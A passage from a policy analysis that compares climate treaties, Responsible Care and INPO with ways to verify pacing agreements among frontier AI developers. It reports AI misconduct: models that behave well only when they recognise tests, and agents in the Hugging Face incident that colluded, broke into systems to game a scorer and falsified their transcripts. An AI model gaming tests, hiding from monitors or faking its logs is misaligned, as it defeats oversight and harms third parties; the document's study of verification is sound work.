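Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 full participants met their obligations, although nine had to buy allowances or credits to do so. Together, the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But about 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", spare allowances held mainly by former communist countries whose industries had collapsed before the treaty was signed, so their targets required little or no effort.

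Researchers disagree about whether the Kyoto Protocol's limits reduced emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated that the limits cut emissions inside the participating countries by about 7%. But these countries then imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so the total emissions from what they consumed did not fall. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, compared large emitters that had targets with similar combinations of countries that had none, and found very little evidence of a reduction.

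Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target. Every five years it must submit a new target, which should go further than the last one. It must also report its progress in a common format for experts to review. It has no legal duty to meet its target, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Nearly every country joined, including China and India, which had no emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

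The pledges fall short of the Paris Agreement's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries keep all their pledges, and about 2.8°C under existing policies. Projections at the time of the agreement were 3 to 3.5°C, but cheaper solar power and batteries explain an unknown part of the drop since then. New pledges were due in February 2025, but fewer than a third of the parties had submitted one by the end of September.

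It is too early to measure compliance with most of the pledges. *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) reports a survey of more than 800 experts on which countries they expected to keep their promises. The experts had the most confidence in the countries with the most ambitious pledges, such as those in Europe. If the experts are right, pledges that members set themselves work best for the members that need the least persuading.

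The Seoul commitments on AI resemble Paris in that each developer sets its own thresholds, but they lack Paris's common reporting format. Adding one would be a modest improvement because outsiders could at least compare companies' promises. Any pacing agreement that leaves out a major developer could have the same problem Kyoto had with imports. If Alder and Birch slow down and Cedar does not, customers and researchers can move to Cedar, and the frontier may advance almost as fast as before.

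Climate negotiators had to satisfy almost 200 governments, while an agreement on frontier AI might need only five or six companies at first. That should make it easier to combine strict terms with full membership. Time is a much greater obstacle for AI. Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, and countries revise their Paris pledges every five years, while Gan's racing developers finish in 18 months. Emissions are also much easier to measure than AI capability, because governments can calculate most of them from fuel records.

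### Responsible Care

Thousands of people died in 1984 when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The disaster damaged the reputation of the chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to join.

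The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. It specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

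King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must file with the US government, and gave more weight to more dangerous substances. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product, then measured how quickly each company improved.

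Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox are cautious about the second finding. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to real progress that probably owed little to the programme.

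Later research with more data pointed to worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Dirtier companies may have been more likely to join the programme, so they corrected for this, partly by using membership of the association before the programme existed. They estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

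The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). In their main estimate, participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching participants with similar non-participants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods therefore found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

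This may be because an explosion is expensive for the company that causes it and embarrassing for the whole industry, while routine pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Members may have used the programme's advice where it served their own interests. If AI developers behaved similarly, shared principles would help them prevent break-ins by their own models, which bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The principles would do less to slow research, because each developer benefits from moving fast.

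As a remedy, the association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a 2014 conference paper covering 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents. By contrast, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation as a feature of effective programmes, together with pressure from governments or campaigners.

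Responsible Care's certifiers checked that a company had a suitable management system, but a company could have one without polluting less. The White House accord on AI has a similar weakness, since its auditors assess whether controls work as the company intended. Under the monitored norm for Alder, Birch and Cedar, an unfavourable finding stops specific work. Responsible Care had no equivalent, so its poor results are weaker evidence against that kind of norm than against general principles.

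There were also far more chemical companies than there are frontier developers, so each had less influence on the industry's reputation and more opportunity to benefit from others' efforts. But King and Lenox could test the companies' claims against years of public emissions data, and nobody could do the same study of AI developers today.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own, higher standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, continued to license and inspect plants.

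About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities reviews each plant. The utility's chief executive hears the criticism in person, and INPO gives the plant a numeric performance rating. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the rating affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer. INPO combines a monitored norm with a numeric score, but reviewers give the score after judging the plant, so the utility cannot simply aim for a fixed quantity.

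INPO has no legal authority, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some utilities to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. According to King and Lenox, INPO also twice showed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which in one case did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

The ratings and reports are confidential. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO sent its evaluations only to member utilities and one utility-owned insurer. NRC inspectors had to read them but could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO officials argued that publication would make staff less candid and utilities more defensive, so that utilities would aim to meet requirements instead of exceeding them.

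Confidentiality kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO did similar work, though by 1991 GAO found no evidence that the agency was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. The temptation to inspect less because of the industry's own safety efforts remains. In April 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) reported that the NRC's chair was defending plans for fewer inspections on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture.

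### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. INPO's chief executive told a government commission in 2010 that a typical reactor was producing 91% of its maximum output, up from 63% in the 1980s. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities gained experience. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output rose by about 10% at plants whose owners began to sell electricity in competitive markets. Reliability overlaps with safety but is not the same, and utilities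 also profit from fewer shutdowns. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

INPO's members also had an unusual reason to inspect each other. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that the utilities founded INPO because the Three Mile Island accident made them realise they were insuring one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

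If Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to share the cost of accidents equally, Alder would pay 30 towards an accident at Birch that cost 90. An inspection that lowered the probability of the accident by 2 percentage points would save Alder 0.6 on average, so Alder would have a reason to help pay for the inspection. Without the agreement, Alder might gain from the accident by winning Birch's customers. But the agreement would also make Birch less careful, because Birch would pay only 30 for its own accident instead of 90. Charging badly rated companies more, as the nuclear insurer does, helps correct this.

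Developers could create a similar arrangement for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the damage is limited and its cost can be estimated. It would not work for the worst disasters, which no group of companies could pay for. Developers would share the harm from those disasters even without such an arrangement, and in Gan's model they race anyway.

Competition is the most important difference between the two industries. In INPO's early decades most utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so an engineer from another utility could examine a plant without threatening its business. Few AI developers would let a rival's engineers study their newest training methods. The AI industry would probably need independent evaluators instead, who would know less about daily work at the frontier than the developers' own staff.

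The US also has no agency that can license frontier AI training or shut it down as the NRC can with nuclear plants, so a body modelled on INPO would have no regulator to turn to when a developer ignored its advice. INPO's reviewers compare plants with practices tested over decades of operation, but reviewers of a new AI model would have few established practices to compare it with. If they visited only every two years, they would also miss several generations of models.

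Even INPO has trouble attracting companies with new technology. Several reactor start-ups have hesitated to join, according to Camacho, and only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. A new AI developer could likewise argue that rules the current leaders wrote for themselves might not suit it.

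After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that American reactors had only 26 owners at the time, which made cooperation easier. The commission also doubted that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could set reliable standards while acting as the industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, but the oil industry still created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the API.

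### What the cases can support

The cases differ in so many ways that they cannot settle whether numbers or norms work better:

| Arrangement | Members | Who checked | What a member lost by falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 guidelines | 19 countries and the EU | The IMF and other members | Nothing beyond criticism |
| Kyoto Protocol | 36 full participants with limits in 2008–2012 | International experts | Future allowances, if it stayed |
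| Paris Agreement | Nearly 200 | International experts | Nothing beyond criticism |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | About 180 companies | The companies themselves | Little, since nobody was expelled |
| INPO | 26 utilities in about 2010 | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Cheaper insurance, standing among its peers and possibly permission to operate |

INPO combined inspections with real consequences, and its members' performance improved more clearly than in the other arrangements. But it also had few members, little competition between them and a strong regulator, and any of these could explain the difference. The cases are also not a representative sample, because researchers chose to study them for their prominence.

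Neither meeting a numeric target nor having an outside check guarantees results. Kyoto's participants met precise, binding targets without clearly reducing emissions, and Responsible Care's certifiers had no detectable effect. In both cases, members could comply without doing much more than they would have done anyway.

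## Checking what happens inside a developer

An outside check can be no better than the information the checker receives. Under the monitored norm for Alder, Birch and Cedar, a model may not help build its successor until an evaluator approves. If Alder broke that rule, it would do so on its own computers, which Birch and Cedar cannot inspect. Someone has to find out what happened and tell them in time for them to respond.

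### Why testing a finished model is not enough

A test shortly before release is early enough for a rule about releases but too late for a rule about training or internal use, because the developer may already have used the model for months. A finished model's answers also don't show which older model wrote its training code, or whether the developer waited the agreed period before using it for research.

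Tests of public models can also miss how fast a developer is moving. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model reported that the company's progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's November estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of those models finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

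Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence that they behave well. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 0.5% of tests and have a 61% chance of passing 100 in a row. A model that also misbehaved in 5% of real tasks but could not recognise tests would have a 0.6% chance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, adds that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that it is hard to tell whether they have.

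### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside the companies. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable.

He took the idea partly from banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangers in time. Anthropic uses the same comparison and admits it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that AI evaluators have only the access a company chooses to give them, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and order changes, and the bank cannot send them away.

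OpenAI promised to match the commitment within days. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One idea under discussion was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work.

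Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced what it had agreed with METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less, under a system of three tiers that NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety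 Push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | With Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture from METR. It worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but concludes that it has not entirely held up in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

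The missing architecture details would matter for checking a compute limit, because an evaluator who doesn't know how many parameters a model uses per token cannot check the developer's total with the parameter formula and has to rely on hardware records. They would matter much less for checking Anthropic's own 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on stronger ones, since the evaluator needs only the date training ended and a log of what the model did next.

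Team size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is fair if METR's presence is treated as a general assurance about Anthropic. Six people could still check a few specific rules well, which is another reason for an agreement to name the decisions it covers.

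### What insiders can learn and what they can publish

METR had already used this kind of access from 12 August to 29 October to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project separate from the embedded team. Anthropic provided data on training and compute, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

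METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could not have ruled that out, because Anthropic keeps its compute figures private. METR could also assess informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. It treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

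The public saw much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. He has a point, since full publication could speed up the race that the evaluator was meant to slow. But with the evidence redacted, Birch and Cedar would act on METR's conclusion only if they trusted METR.

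The same project shows why an outsider should read a company's private documents. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just under two and suggested that the true figure was probably lower, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

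METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rival that had read only the public version would probably have been more reassured than METR was.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

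Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

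OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been working on hacking exercises that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not built such a check. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but nobody could find out why without the agents' own records.

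These records also had weaknesses. The agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries. A rule that relies on access logs therefore needs to require that they be stored where no model can alter them. The researchers also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

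OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned remedies. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI also let them quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says in The Decoder that a fuller investigation would need the ability to run the models again and search their training data. Removing parts of that data could also help show what caused the behaviour.

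METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026), so an embedded evaluator who relied on the company's alerts would have missed it too. An investigation like METR's could establish whether Alder's model had worked on its successor, as long as Alder kept complete records and handed them all over. But it would be slow, and someone would first need a reason to ask for it.

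### Audits and the laws that require them

A periodic auditor examines a past period and reports on whether the company's controls worked. This requires less access than embedding an auditor in the company, but the evidence quickly goes out of date. METR's conclusion about Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had trained newer ones.

Audits also vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers could not examine the evidence behind the report. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" for the hardest questions, because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove false.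 An auditor can check whether Alder kept to a waiting period, but there is no settled method for checking whether its model would try to escape human control.

Few laws require outside audits of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year, so the research that most worries Amodei may be well advanced by the time the requirement takes effect.

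The White House accord calls for external auditors sooner, but it is voluntary. Amodei wants a federal law that requires both audits and embedded evaluators. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

### Government tests, incident reports and staff

Government testers can use secret knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack, and they have no product to sell. The American and British AI safety institutes ran their first joint pre-release test in 2024, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got it to provide answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Governments can learn from such tests what a model can do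 before the public gets it, but not when the developer began using it internally. The arrangement with the American institute was also voluntary.

Developers file incident reports themselves after a defined event. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York requires one within 72 hours. These deadlines do not help if the developer has not noticed the incident.

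The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions can make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. Both problems are real, though the Forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting duties because they would have to do the reporting. A breach of a pacing rule might never appear in an incident report. If Alder's model starts work on its successor two weeks early, for example, there is no damage or injury to report.

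The Forum's members also share information under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The agreement does not cover how much compute a member uses or how fast it is training.

Employees may know about a breach long before an auditor arrives. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given quarter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that quarter is 64% if 50 people know, but 10% if Alder tells only five. Staff disclosures are therefore better at exposing a large secret training run than a small change in how one team uses a model. Employees may also see only part of a project and misunderstand it.

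SB 53 protects some employees, mainly those who work on the risk of critical incidents, from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Breaking a private pacing agreement might not count as either. A developer could extend the protection to reports of a breach by writing the agreement into its published framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

### Chips, cloud providers and power

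Records of computing equipment depend less on the developer's honesty because other companies hold many of them. Chipmakers have sales records, cloud providers have rental records, and power companies know how much electricity a site uses. If each of Alder's 20,000 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site draws 28 megawatts, which Alder could not hide from its power company.

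These records could reveal a large undeclared data centre within weeks, but they show little about what the chips are doing. In a big pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so their power use can rise and fall in step. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when it serves customers.

A meter would certainly miss the kind of cheating in Gan's model, where Alder gains a 14-month lead by moving about 0.27% of its compute into capability research. That is equivalent to 54 of its 20,000 chips. An inspector might catch it by sampling. Suppose every chip kept a record of what it ran, and the inspector examined 500 randomly chosen hours of chip time. The chance of including at least one hour of the hidden work is:

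1 − (1 − 0.0027)^500 ≈ 74%

With 1,000 hours it rises to 93%. But the inspector would have to recognise the work as capability research even if Alder had labelled it as something else, and Alder could run it on undeclared chips. Sampling therefore works best with chip sales records, which help to find undeclared chips, and an embedded evaluator who understands the projects.

### Who pays, who can dismiss and who reads

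An evaluator with good access may still hesitate to use it. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free use of companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits in the Hugging Face investigation.

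Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Even an unpaid evaluator can lose its access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several companies, any of which could withdraw partway through for any reason. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR stood by its conclusions but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again had influenced its drafting and redactions. Every invited evaluator faces this pressure. In September, evaluators published a letter calling for control over their own findings, broad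 access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have since signed it.

Alder, Birch and Cedar could reduce the pressure by paying into a common fund and agreeing that no company may dismiss an evaluator on its own. They would also have to decide who reads the reports. Birch learns nothing if only Alder's board reads the reports on Alder, but letting everyone read them in full would expose Alder's secrets. A workable compromise is to publish the verdict, the date and the extent of any redactions, and to let a second evaluator see the full evidence.

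Companies also worry that their secrets could be stolen. An evaluator that works with several developers holds information from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May attackers had tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

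### Evidence for each kind of rule

Each kind of rule needs different evidence, and the delays below are rough estimates:

| Rule | Best evidence | Likely delay | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval between public releases | Release dates | None | Internal use of unreleased models |
| Ceiling on training compute | Chip, cloud and power records, checked against training logs | Weeks | Undeclared chips, or a run split across several sites |
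| Minimum share of compute for safety | Random samples of job records, with an embedded evaluator to judge their purpose | Weeks to months | Capability research under a safety label |
| Waiting period before a new model does research | Tamper-proof access logs, read by an embedded evaluator, and staff disclosures | Days | A new model described as a minor update |
| Approval before a model works on its successor | The evaluator's own tests, training records and interviews, then access logs | Weeks | Behaviour that the model hides during tests |
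| Capability threshold for release | Government or independent tests | Weeks | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out |
| Controls against break-ins by models | Periodic audits, incident reports and investigations | Months | Break-ins that nobody notices |

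## Who convenes, judges and revises an agreement

Evidence of a breach has no effect until somebody decides what it means. Suppose Alder's access logs show that its new model worked on the successor's training code nine days before the outside evaluator reached a finding. Alder replies that the model only corrected errors in code its engineers had written. Under the monitored norm, an institution would have six tasks:

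| Task | In Alder's case |
|---|---|
| Define terms | Decide whether correcting errors "helps to build" a successor |
| Receive confidential information | Read Alder's code and logs without passing them to Birch or Cedar |
| Judge a case | Decide whether Alder broke the rule |
| Publish reasons | Tell Birch and Cedar enough to trust the decision |
| Revise the rule | Change the wording if it forbids harmless work |
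| Respond to a breach | Stop the work, fine Alder or release the others from their promise |

Someone also has to convene the companies, which is much easier. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Under one principle, developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles are not meant to shape regulation, and the King cannot decide whether Alder's share of the responsibility was proportionate.

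### The Frontier Model Forum

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already share safety information under an agreement of March 2025. One member can warn another about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards), an attempt to steal model weights, or a model's new ability to act autonomously. The recipient can use the warning to test its own model, fix a flaw or prepare for an incident, but not to make its model more capable. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an exchange limited to members, though the organisation now hopes to include other developers and governments.

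The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of information sharing led to concrete security improvements at its members, but gives no examples. Sharing is voluntary, so if Alder does not disclose a dangerous capability, the Forum cannot demand its records, rule on its conduct or punish it.

Giving the Forum those powers could damage the work it does now. A Forum brief warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Alder's engineers would write fewer frank warnings to Birch if the Forum might later use them as evidence against Alder. An agreement on pace would therefore work better if the Forum remained a channel for warnings and a separate body acted as judge.

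### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would judge models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process with these steps:

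1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as "frontier-class".
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
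5. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writes its own secret ones so that developers cannot train for them.

The plan has strong provisions for defining terms and revising rules. Quarterly updates would be far quicker than waiting for a legislature to amend a compute threshold. A developer that failed a test would also face a severe penalty, losing access to the American market. But the essay does not say whether the body would publish reasons for its decisions.

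The review would also let Alder use an unreleased model to build the next one, as would any test tied to release. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so read literally, it would allow a company to hand over its model two days before release. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say who would decide this or on what evidence.

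TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day. About a month earlier, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model had shown that the US government could switch off the most powerful models overnight, and the industry wanted a more orderly procedure. Hassabis expects companies to seek the frontier label for its prestige. That may be true while the label leads only to a test, but it would be less attractive if it could also lead to a slowdown.

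Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider the FINRA model reasonable but think its success depends on details that nobody has settled. Two of them have held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They compare a developer-funded body with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

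They propose dividing the work by who pays for it. Only funders outside the industry would pay the people who define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. Each developer would commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Results would come in three layers: public ratings, findings for the developer alone, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Birch and Cedar would see Alder's rating, which might be enough if they trusted the testers.

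Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously, instead of certifying one model on one day, because models change so quickly. Continuous monitoring of what models do would improve on Responsible Care's ineffective certification, but certifying that a company has good procedures would not.

### The version without the government

By September the government was no longer part of the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned to create a body themselves, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety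 Group Takes Shape*, says they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already confirmed the three companies' work on a standards body.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, lists the intended functions of an AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. It would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. Specifying how to carry out promises would be the most useful function for a monitored norm, because it would give several companies the same definition of a vague term. The founders had not decided whether the organization would also test models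 itself.

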